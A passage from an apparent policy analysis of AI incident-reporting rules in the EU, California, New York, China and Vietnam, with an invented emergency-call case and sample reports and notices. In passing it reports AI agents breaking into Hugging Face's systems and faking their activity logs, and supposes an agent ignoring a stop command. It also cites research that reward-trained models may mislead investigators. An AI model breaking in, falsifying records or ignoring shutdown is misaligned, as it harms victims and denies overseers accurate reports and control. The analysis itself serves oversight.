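| 6 March | The call centre reviews the call and identifies a serious incident | The call centre must immediately inform the first service provider and then the authority, by 7 March under the draft guidance |
| 7 March | The first service provider receives the message | Its outer limit is 22 March |
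| 10 March | Its tests show that the product has ranked the dialect too low since the update | It must report to the market surveillance authority immediately, on 10 March |
| 13 March | It sends its test results to the developer | The developer's 15 days probably start, so its report to the AI Office is due by 28 March |
| 20 March | The developer confirms that its update caused the fault | On the reading most generous to the developer, the 15 days start only now and end on 4 April |
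| 12 May | The corrected model is in service, and the incident is resolved | The developer's final report is due by 11 July |

The service provider's deadline is 10 March, because by then the link is clearly likely. A strict authority might argue for 7 March if the call centre's message already described both the low ranking and the late response. The provider can avoid this dispute by sending an incomplete report on 7 March and adding its test results later. The outer limit of 22 March matters only if the provider investigates slowly. If the period starts when the call centre became aware, that limit is 21 March.

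28 March is the safer date for the developer because the Code covers suspected as well as confirmed involvement, and the test results give the developer good grounds for suspicion. If it files on 28 March, it must send the AI Office an update by 25 April. If another caller suffers similar harm before the report is due, the developer may include that incident in the same report, but the original deadline still applies. Article 73 has no such provision, so the service provider should expect to report each incident separately.

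If the caller had died on 3 March, the service provider would have to report as soon as it suspected a connection, probably on 7 March and no later than 17 March. The developer's report would be due by 23 March. The two-day limit would not apply whether or not the caller had died, because a wrong ranking does not irreversibly disrupt the emergency service and the fault affects only one country.

The developer's dates all depend on the service provider's message of 13 March, which the AI Act doesn't expressly require. Without that message, the developer might not learn of its model's involvement for months, and its 15-day period would not start until it did.

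### When one event falls under several EU laws

The AI Act limits duplicate reports for medical devices and diagnostic tests, which already have their own incident rules. Under Article 73(10), an incident involving these products must be reported under the Act only if it infringes fundamental rights. That report goes to an authority the member state chooses for this purpose, while injuries are reported through the medical device system. A single fault can still require both reports. For example, if a diagnostic product misses skin cancer more often in patients with dark skin, the missed cancers are injuries and the difference in treatment may be unlawful discrimination.

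Article 73(9) applies a similar limit to the sensitive uses in Annex III. If other EU legislation imposes "equivalent" reporting duties on the provider, Article 73 requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The article does not define "equivalent". As worded, the limit applies whenever the provider is subject to such legislation, even if that legislation does not cover the particular incident.

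This could leave a gap in the emergency-call case. Suppose the first service provider is subject to the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. The dialect fault does not disrupt the service or compromise its security, so NIS2 probably requires no report. If NIS2 still counted as equivalent, Article 73(9) would remove the duty to report the caller's injury, and the service provider would not have to report it to any authority. The better reading is that a law is equivalent only if it requires reports of the same kind of harm. The Commission's draft guidance discusses how Article 73 interacts with other reporting duties, as Latham & Watkins note, so the final version would be a good place to settle the question.

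Most overlaps arise when someone attacks a system. Suppose an attacker exploits a security flaw in the emergency-call product, copies callers' recordings and lowers the ranking of urgent calls, and a caller suffers serious harm. Several reports could follow:

- **Network security.** NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident.
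- **Product cybersecurity.** The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.
- **Data protection.** Under the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, the organisation responsible for the recordings has 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the data protection authority.
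- **AI.** Article 73 requires a report as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most.

A bank would face an even shorter deadline under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The bank would have to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major.

Because the deadlines differ, cybersecurity authorities may learn of the attack two weeks before the AI authority does. They may treat it as a data theft and never ask whether the rankings changed. A company already preparing a 24-hour warning should therefore send the AI authority a short notice at the same time. This takes little extra work, since the basic facts are the same.

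### The plan for a single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law known as the Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that postponed the high-risk AI rules. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Digital Omnibus would create a central platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, where companies could file such reports once and have them shared with several authorities.

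Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* lists six sets of rules that the proposal would affect: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the eIDAS rules on electronic identification. The AI Act is not among them. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to include it.

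The proposal would also leave many differences between the laws in place. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, NIS2 would keep its triggers, required contents and deadlines, and the platform would forward each notice to the right national body. A company would save time on filing but would still have to work out which laws applied and when each period started.

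France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in March 2026 that a single EU platform for incident notifications would add complexity, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. Opponents also worried about national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. This concern is reasonable because a central collection of reports about unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers and foreign intelligence services.

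The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want an entry point in each member state instead of a single one for the EU, a more harmonised framework for notices, and rules for cross-border incidents. The European Parliament had not agreed on its own position at that time, and final negotiations cannot begin until it does.

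National entry points would help a company that has to file several reports in one country more than a company that has to report the same incident in ten countries. AI companies often have to report in many countries, because a faulty model update can reach customers across the EU on the same day.

### Federal rules in place of state reports

To address overlapping laws, California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, but it must be "substantially equivalent" to the state's rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

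A frontier developer that wants to use the alternative must declare this to the office. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section, and failing to meet it violates California law. Because the office can designate a guidance document, a federal standard that is voluntary elsewhere could become binding on a developer that chooses it. If the federal standard becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

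New York's version also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file the original. This improves on California's rule, under which the state could accept a federal system and then stop receiving the reports itself. Sending the copy takes the developer almost no extra work.

Moran's draft sets a seven-day deadline, which is shorter than California's 15 days but much longer than New York's 72 hours. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, California could plausibly accept its timing, but New York would have difficulty calling it substantially equivalent. A developer might then follow the federal rule for California and still have to file separately in New York. Both states would also have to consider whether the federal law had anything like their 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

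### How short the deadlines should be

Short deadlines are most useful when other people are still in danger. If a developer has withdrawn a faulty update from every customer, a report in two weeks may protect people almost as well as one in two days. But if other service providers still use the update, or an AI agent is still attacking other companies, the authority needs to know quickly so it can warn them. In the Hugging Face breach, the models carried out thousands of actions within hours.

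An early report also helps preserve evidence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of the incident. Once a company has reported an incident to an authority, it will also find it harder to explain deleting the logs.

However, the people who understand a fault best are usually the ones trying to stop it, and reporting takes some of their time. First accounts are also often wrong. A company that fears being held to an early mistake may write as little as possible or have lawyers rework every sentence. Arnold and Llerena argue that only a small subset of the most severe incidents requires a rapid response from the police and others, and that even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow longer deadlines.

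However, a longer deadline does not guarantee a complete report. The evidence that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs became public in late August 2026, about six weeks after the breach, so a report filed on the fifteenth day could easily have missed it. Waiting for a full explanation would have delayed the report far too long for it to serve as a warning.

The usual compromise is to report in stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a rapid report would interfere with containing an incident, the company send a simple notice first, then a fuller report once it has resolved the incident or officials ask for one. This also gives companies less excuse for a slow investigation, since the first notice does not need to explain the cause. The Commission has also tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. The firm act legal says the Commission has made clear that reporting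 a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The existing laws vary in how firmly they require the later stages:

- **China** requires a preliminary report within four hours, a full report within 72 hours and an analysis within 30 days of resolution.
- **The Code of Practice** requires an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.
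- **Article 73** allows an incomplete first report and requires a complete one afterwards, but sets no separate deadline for completing it.
- **California and New York** let a developer amend its report when it learns more, but do not require it to.

The American approach is the weakest. A New York developer could send a few accurate sentences within 72 hours, discover a month later that the incident was far more serious, and have no duty under the incident section to update its report. California allows 15 days for the first report and doesn't require a second one either.

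The Code has the opposite problem, because its four-weekly updates stop once the incident is "resolved", meaning that the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The developer makes that judgement first, so it can end the updates by declaring the incident resolved too early. The AI Office could limit this by asking for the supporting evidence straight away, instead of waiting up to 60 days for the final report.

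## What an incident report must contain and who may see it

California requires only four items in an incident report, so a developer can report on time in four sentences and tell the authority almost nothing. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has dozens of fields. Neither the EU nor the American state laws require the authority to publish a report, so few people outside government will read one.

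### The required items

Under SB 53, California's reporting form must cover:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the State Senate lists the same four items. Both laws specify what the form must include, so the state offices could arguably add questions, though it is less clear whether developers would have to answer them.

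The fourth item concerns models that a developer uses internally, sometimes before the public knows they exist. Large frontier developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An official who learns that an incident involved internal use can check whether the latest summary mentioned the danger.

Article 34 of the Model Law, in DigiChina's translation, instead requires the service provider to report how the incident happened, how far its effects reach, what the provider has done about them, what users can do to limit the damage, and how to contact the provider. The authority can see from this whether people are still in danger, but it may not learn the cause.

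In the EU, the details come from forms. The one for high-risk systems is meant to harmonise what national authorities receive, according to the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*. The draft form itself, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), asks for:

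- the dates of the incident, of its detection, and of the company's realisation that it had to report;
- the type of harm, chosen from a list based on Article 3(49);
- whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final, and when to expect the next one;
- other authorities that have already received a report, and under which law;
- the system's name, purpose, software version and registration number in the EU database;
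- what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause;
- the estimated number of users affected, and who was operating the system;
- the measures taken so far and the investigations still planned;
- in the final report, the root cause and whether the company's risk assessment is still adequate.

The separate dates for detection and awareness could show that an investigation was slow. If a company detected an incident on 7 March but realised only on 21 March that it had to report it, the authority can ask what happened in between. The company can conclude in its final report, with reasons, that the incident was not reportable, so a company in doubt can report first and correct the classification later.

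The form seems to be based on rules for physical products. It refers to the "manufacturer" and has boxes for a batch number and firmware, but none clearly meant for the AI model the product runs on. The box labelled "Model" is next to the catalogue number, so it probably means the model of the product. The form also has a place for the number of users affected, but not for the number of other people affected. In the emergency-call case the only known user is the call centre, so the correct entry would be one, even if the fault had endangered thousands of callers.

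The Commission published a separate form for models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The form's fields follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). An initial report under the Code covers seven items: the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the material available on the model's role, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities.

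The final report must also contain a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed, and describe any related pattern the developer has found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. A developer that doesn't yet have some of the information must say so in the report. It must also keep its documentation for at least five years. The law firm act legal points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

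| Item | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Model Law, Article 34 | EU form, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Not listed | Yes, including detection and awareness | Start and end |
| Description | Short and plain | How it happened | Comprehensive | Chain of events |
| People affected | No | Scope of impact | Number of users | Victim or affected group |
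| Version or model | No | No | Software version of the product | Model involved |
| Evidence | No | No | No | Description of available material |
| Measures taken | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice on what others can do | No | Yes, for users | No | Yes, for authorities |
| Root cause | No | No | In the final report | In the final report |
| Related near misses | No | No | No | In the final report |
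| Internal use | Yes | No | No | No |

### What an authority can do with the answers

To judge how urgent a case is, an official needs to know how serious the harm is, how many people are exposed and whether the danger has stopped. A date and a short description may not show any of this. Article 34's items on impact and remedies are more useful for this, although they fill only a few lines.

To find other exposed services, an authority needs the name and version of the underlying model so that it can ask the developer who else received that version. None of the lists requires the names of the developer's other customers, probably because a service provider would not know them. But the developer does, and the Code could have required developers to report them.

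To verify a repair, the authority needs to know what caused the incident, what the provider did to fix it, which versions were faulty, and which version is corrected. It can then ask for test results on the faulty and corrected versions. A report that says only that the model has been retrained is not enough, because the retraining may have missed the fault or created another.

The evidence may be unreliable. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that models trained through rewards (reinforcement learning) have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science lacks reliable methods to minimise the problem. The faked activity logs in the Hugging Face breach make this a practical concern. A good report would separate records the model could have altered from those it could not, but none of the lists includes this.

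Incidents can be compared only if companies use the same categories in the same way. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for AI incident reports and for the analyses that follow. The EU is working towards common categories. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align EU reporting with the framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wherever possible. The short statements California requires will be harder to count or sort because each developer chooses its own words.

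### Four sentences for California

The emergency-call case is almost certainly not reportable in California, so a different invented incident has to show what the state would receive. Suppose a developer loses control of a frontier model and somebody is injured. The following report appears to satisfy all four items:

> The incident occurred on 4 May 2027. It qualifies because loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury. An AI agent ignored a command to stop and kept operating a customer's laboratory equipment, injuring one person. The incident was not associated with internal use.

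The state still doesn't know which model or version was involved, why the command failed, whether the agent is still running, which other companies use the model, or whether anybody has kept the logs. Officials can ask, but SB 53's incident section gives them no express power to demand an answer.

A short form makes sense when a company has only hours to file it. It fits New York's 72-hour deadline fairly well, but a California developer has 15 days and could answer more questions. Updates are optional in both states, so a developer may file nothing after the short report.

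The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists the use of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. These choices include how officials triage reports, or sort them by urgency, and which companies the rules should cover. The report also recommends that California ensure the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

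The reasoning behind SB 53 is that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The law is supposed to produce evidence that eases this choice, by trusting companies to manage risks and letting the government verify their claims. The four items are much better suited to trusting companies than to verifying their claims. An official can't verify a developer's account of an incident without knowing which model version to examine.

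Triage also depends on detail. Incident reports could be sorted by whether the danger continues, how many services share the fault and how severe the harm could become, but the present form has no questions about these. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to sort them.

Newsom's administration wants to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to recommendations released on 18 November and described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Both proposals would need to become law before they changed what a developer has to file.

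### A model report for the emergency-call case

The first service provider could send the national authority the following initial report. The dates come from the earlier 2028 timeline, and the other details are invented. The report includes items from the Commission's form and a few that the form lacks, such as the underlying model and the people affected.

| Item | Initial report, 10 March 2028 |
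|---|---|
| Status | Initial; next report by 24 March |
| Type of harm | Serious harm to a person's health |
| Dates | Harm on 3 March; message from the call centre on 7 March; likely link found on 10 March |
| Product and model | Emergency-call product, version 4.2, running on the developer's model as updated on 21 February |
| What happened | The product ranked an urgent call in one dialect too low. The caller waited too long for help |
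| Likely cause | The update. The product now ranks 31 of 40 urgent test calls in the dialect too low, compared with 2 of 40 before. The developer has not confirmed the cause |
| People affected | One caller known to be harmed. The call centre is checking about 200 other calls in the dialect |
| Current danger | The call centre has sorted calls by hand since 6 March. Other companies use the same model and may have the same fault |
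| Evidence | The call centre and the provider have saved the recording, ranking, logs and settings |
| Next steps | Send the test results to the developer by 13 March and ask it to keep a copy of the updated model; return to the earlier model after testing it |
| Other reports | The call centre informed this authority on 7 March |
| Contact | A named engineer, reachable day and night |

The authority can act on this report even though the cause is unconfirmed. The line on current danger may be the most valuable, because it shows that the call centre is safe for now but others may not be. The authority should contact the developer next.

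After the corrected model enters service on 12 May, the final report would add:

- **The cause.** The update's training data contained far fewer examples of the dialect, and the model began to misread common expressions for pain.
- **The link to the injury.** The earlier model ranks the caller's recording as urgent and the updated one does not. A correct ranking would have brought help about 20 minutes sooner, and a doctor explains what difference that would have made.
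- **Other callers.** Nine of the 200 waited too long, but none was injured.
- **The repair.** The corrected model ranks 39 of the 40 test calls properly and performs no worse on other dialects.
- **The risk assessment.** The old one was inadequate because it covered only tests before release. The provider now tests every update by dialect before using it.
- **Other companies.** The developer has warned its other customers, including the second service provider, and the report gives the date.

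The Commission's form has no box for the last item, so it would have to go under "General comments". If the model has systemic risk, the developer's own report to the AI Office could add information the service provider cannot have, such as near misses in other customers' products.

### Who may read the report

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, so the public has no right to request them, but the exemption doesn't expressly forbid the state to publish them. The incident section sets no end date for the exemption. The exemption also covers reports from employees and the summaries on internal use.

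The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Lawmakers may receive versions that omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

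California's list of recipients does not include other companies, other states or foreign regulators. New York's list is wider, because its office may share reports with "other governmental entities", taking into account the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate. Shared reports remain exempt from New York's freedom of information law. New York could therefore send a report to California, which has no equally clear power to do the same in return.

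The AI Act is more flexible. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests in the information they obtain, but still allows them to exchange information and issue warnings. When an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. Anyone can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access law, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

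Under the Code, the public may also learn of an incident indirectly. A developer may have to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable, after a serious incident or near miss. It must publish a summary of the update if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

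### The annual summaries

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

This could work well with hundreds of incidents, but very few companies train frontier models and the statutory definition is narrow. If there are only two incidents in a year, a useful description may identify the developers, and a properly anonymous one may include little more than the number of incidents. The first summary may also omit the Hugging Face breach and the takeover of the German wiki, which apparently fell outside SB 53.

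New York's annual report starts a year later, in 2028, and has a broader scope. Besides the anonymised incidents, it must include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could discuss an important event that fell outside the legal definition of an incident.

### Secrecy and publication

Companies will probably write more candidly if competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers can't read their reports. If an authority published everything, companies might soon have lawyers write the reports to disclose as little as possible. A published root cause analysis may also reveal how a developer trains its models, and a precise account of how an agent escaped a test could help somebody repeat the escape.

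The Commission has assured companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and its form for high-risk systems includes a similar statement. This may make companies less afraid to report, but it doesn't stop an injured person's lawyer from using the facts in a report the lawyer obtains.

A company has less reason to keep details of an incident secret once it has fixed the problem, because a repaired security flaw is less useful to attackers unless copies of the faulty model are still in circulation. Trade secrets may still need protection after the repair, but the model version, the type of failure and the date of the repair are rarely trade secrets. Someone outside the company should review what it wants to withhold.

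Secrecy also prevents other companies from learning from an incident. After OpenAI made the Hugging Face breach public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A confidential report to one state office would probably not have prompted developers to look for them.

Publication also lets people judge how the authority handles reports. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of incident reports in California are unclear. If the reports stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the office acted on them. Secrecy would also fit poorly with the purpose stated on the state's own reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which describes mandatory reporting as a way to inform both the government and the public. The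 European Commission also lists public trust among the aims of Article 73.

A reasonable compromise would keep the full report confidential but require the authority to publish a short notice about each incident. The notice could give the model and version, describe the failure and its effects, and state whether a correction is available. The authority could delay publishing details that would help an attacker, but it should have to give a reason and set a date to review the decision.

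In the emergency-call case, such a notice would alert the second service provider even if the developer had never sent a warning.

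## When users must be told

Incident reports go to public authorities, so the people who rely on a faulty AI system may never see them. The AI laws passed in the EU, California, New York, Illinois and Vietnam give users no general right to be told about an incident. The two Chinese drafts go further. Data protection law can also require that users be told, but only when an incident affects personal data.

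### Notice under the AI laws and drafts

The clearest rule is Article 34 of the Model Law, which requires a service provider to inform users "in a timely manner" after a security incident, unless the provider's measures prevent harm to them. The duty applies to every kind of AI and has no severity threshold. Developers have no matching duty, presumably because they seldom know who the users are.

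It is less clear what the service provider should tell users. In DigiChina's translation, the list of required contents grammatically applies to the provider's report to the government. But the list includes steps users can take to limit the damage, which are of little use to an official. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has a very similar list for notices to individuals, so the drafters probably meant users to receive the same information.

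Under Article 55 of the Scholars' Draft, by Zhang and colleagues, developers and service providers of critical AI must promptly "disclose the security risks to users" when they find them, even if no incident has occurred. The draft has no comparable rule for other AI. Its articles on incidents require reports only to the authority. Article 33 gives users a right to know about a product's limitations and potential risks, but does not specify whether a newly discovered fault requires a new notice. If an ordinary customer-service chatbot gave thousands of people wrong answers about refunds, the company could plausibly argue that it need not notify any of them.

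The EU AI Act contains no general duty to tell end users about an incident. Article 73, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires a report to the authorities and does not mention users. Under Article 20, the closest provision, a provider that corrects or recalls a non-compliant high-risk system must inform deployers and the companies in the supply chain, according to the European Commission. The provider would therefore have to tell a hospital that uses the system, but not the hospital's patients.

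Two other articles of the Act entitle people outside the supply chain to some information. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people if a high-risk system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. Neither article requires anyone to disclose that the system has malfunctioned. After a fault, an authority can use Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, to make a company alert end users at risk, but users then depend on the authority to give that order.

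In the United States, incident reports under the state laws go only to public bodies. In Illinois, these include the Attorney General as well as the responsible agency, according to Levi and colleagues. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, but the law does not require anyone to warn them. SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that stays silent has probably not made a statement. The incident section of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, also does not require notice to users.

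Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Users can read the disclosure, but it covers the effect on the company's finances and operations and need not include advice for users. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could also pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its system is by concealing known security weaknesses. This gives companies a reason to be open with users, but does not require them to notify users after every incident.

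Vietnam's law requires users to record serious incidents and promptly report them, but Article 12 does not expressly require anyone to warn users. According to VGP's translation, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to give users and affected persons public information that includes risk warnings. These are general warnings about the system, and the article does not require an update after an incident.

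The broadest binding rule on notifying users is Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law, which is not specific to AI. Providers of network products and services that discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) must promptly inform users, even if no personal data has leaked. This rule should cover an online AI assistant that attackers can hijack.

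It is doubtful whether Article 24 requires providers to tell users about a harmful error that involves no security flaw, and a Chinese regulator could read it either way. The words "other risks" could cover the dialect fault in the emergency-call product. But they appear in a law about network security, and Article 27's examples of security risks are vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks and intrusions.

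| Rule | Who must receive a notice | What triggers it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law, Article 34 | Users | A security incident | No, a draft |
| Scholars' Draft, Article 55 | Users of critical AI | Discovery of a security risk | No, a draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Deployers and companies in the supply chain | A high-risk system breaches the Act's requirements | No, postponed |
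| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No users | Not applicable | Only in California |
| Vietnam's AI law | Users and affected persons, but only general risk warnings | The provider offers a high-risk system | Yes |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, Article 24 | Users of network products and services | Discovery of a defect, vulnerability or other risk | Yes |

### The call centre, its staff and the callers

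Even a duty to inform "users" may not cover the people in danger. In the emergency-call case, the call centre is the business customer that bought the product. Its call handlers are the end users, who see the rankings on their screens. The callers are affected persons, who do not use the product and may not know that it exists.

The call centre needs a notice because it can switch off the ranking. The handlers need the same information before their next shift, in a form they can follow while taking calls. The law usually leaves it to the employer to tell them. For example, a notice under Article 20 of the AI Act would go to the call centre as deployer, and the article does not require the call centre to pass it on.

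The callers have the most at stake and the weakest position. The AI Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union", according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, but gives them no right to be notified of an incident. Vietnam's definition of affected persons includes people whose health or access to services suffers indirectly. Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft would let people whose interests an AI product may significantly affect ask for an explanation or for a new decision with human participation. A caller can use such a right only after learning that an AI system ranked the call, and a new ranking a week later would not help.

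When someone asks a consumer chatbot about the dose of a medicine, the user is also the person at risk, so a notice to users reaches the right person. A notice to users works much worse for systems that assess other people, such as job applicants, borrowers and emergency callers, because the people at risk are not the users. The EU considers many of these uses high-risk.

Some victims have no connection with the service. Hugging Face was not using the models that broke into its systems in July 2026, so a rule about notifying users would not have required OpenAI to contact it. Hugging Face would count as an affected person under Vietnam's law, whose definition includes organisations, but the law does not require affected persons to be notified of an incident. A developer that traces an attack to its own model should have to tell the victim directly, since the victim may still need to find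 and stop other intrusions.

### When personal data leaks

Data protection law often requires organisations to notify people when AI law does not. Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must tell people about a breach that is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. It must do so "without undue delay", and the article sets no limit in hours, unlike the 72-hour rule for notifying the authority. The notice must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, the measures taken or planned, and whom to contact.

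Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires similar notices, as Global Law Office (2022), a Chinese law firm, observes. It applies when personal information is leaked, tampered with or lost. According to a translation from CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the duty covers an event that "occurs or may occur", so a suspected leak can be enough. This starting point is broader than the EU's because it does not require a high risk.

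The Chinese notice must cover the kinds of information involved, the cause, the possible harm, the organisation's remedies, what people can do to protect themselves and how to reach the organisation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Security Requirements and Breach Notification*. Article 44 of the Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to tell users about leaks of personal information. In the United States, all 50 states have breach notification laws with differing requirements, as Merken and Scarcella report, and some federal laws cover industries such as healthcare and finance.

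These laws protect the person the data describes, whether or not that person uses the system. If a thief copied recordings from the emergency-call product, callers could have a right to be told even if they had never heard of it. The call centre would normally be the controller and would have to tell them after hearing from the first service provider. If the product instead left a caller waiting for an ambulance, the GDPR's breach rule would not require anyone to tell the caller.

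Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. An AI system can produce a harmful result without such a breach, for example when it uses accurate data on a secure server with the right permissions.

| Incident | Personal data breach under the GDPR? |
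|---|---|
| The product ranks calls in one dialect too low | No |
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | No |
| A recruitment system wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Usually not, unless someone can extract personal data from them |
| An AI agent deletes a clinic's patient records | Probably, if a security failure made the deletion possible |
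| A chatbot shows one person's private conversation to another | Yes |
| An attacker copies emergency callers' recordings | Yes |

In the first three incidents, the breach rules give users and other affected people no right to a notice, however serious the harm. They may still learn of the problem under other laws, such as rules on consumer products or medical devices. Merken and Scarcella identify a similar gap in the United States, where a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if it does not involve a data breach, affect investors, harm consumers or trigger industry rules.

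The data rules can also place the duty to notify on the victim. If an escaped AI agent copied personal data from another company's systems, that company would normally be the controller and would have to notify its own customers, even if the agent's developer knew much more about what the agent had taken.

### What a notice is for

Notifying users can help them protect themselves, claim redress and decide whether to keep using a service. These purposes require different information at different times.

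Self-protection is the most urgent. The notice should describe the danger and the action to take, and it should go out as soon as the fault is plausible, even if nobody knows the cause. A long explanation would get in the way. In the emergency-call case, the call centre that reported the fault has already switched to sorting calls by hand, but the product may be running in other call centres. On 7 March 2028, the day it received the report, the first service provider could send them this:

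> Our product may be ranking urgent calls in one dialect too low. Stop using the ranking for any calls and sort them all by hand until you hear from us. Do not delete any recordings or logs. We are testing the product now and will write again by 10 March. You can reach an engineer at any hour on the number below.

The message covers all calls because handlers cannot identify the dialect in advance. It gives a date for the next message so that centres do not go back to the ranking just because they have heard nothing. If the tests find no fault, the provider can withdraw the warning on 10 March, and the centres will have lost three days of automatic ranking.

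An injured person seeking redress needs more detail about their own case. They need to know that an AI system played a part, what it got wrong, when this happened and which company is responsible. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, generally gives people three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone who is not told about these things therefore does not lose the claim immediately, but the evidence may disappear much sooner, since the AI Act requires deployers to keep automatic logs for only six months.

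The call centre should write to the injured caller. It has the caller's details and already has a relationship with them, and it would have to share sensitive data if the service provider wrote instead. Its letter could read:

> You called us on 3 March and waited too long for help. A computer program that helps us decide which calls are most urgent ranked yours too low. We no longer use that ranking. We do not yet know how much the delay contributed to your injury. We kept the recording of your call, and you can ask for a copy. The office below can explain how to complain or claim compensation, and speak with you in your dialect.

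The call centre can hold this letter until the tests of 10 March have shown that the ranking was probably wrong, but it should not wait for the final report, which arrives months later. It can send another letter once it knows how much difference the delay made.

People need to know the cause, the repair and whether the same fault has happened before to make an informed choice about the service. With an emergency line, that choice belongs to the city that pays for the product and can change supplier, since an injured caller cannot choose another emergency number. The information is also useful to future customers, so a public notice is more suitable than a private letter. The company can publish it after the repair, when the facts are more certain.

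The EU's General Product Safety Regulation bans expressions such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" in recall notices for consumer products, because they can make a hazard sound smaller than it is. AI companies would do well to follow the same rule in all of these messages. They should not, for example, tell users "We have improved our ranking quality" after fixing a fault that delayed an ambulance.

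### What breach notification has achieved

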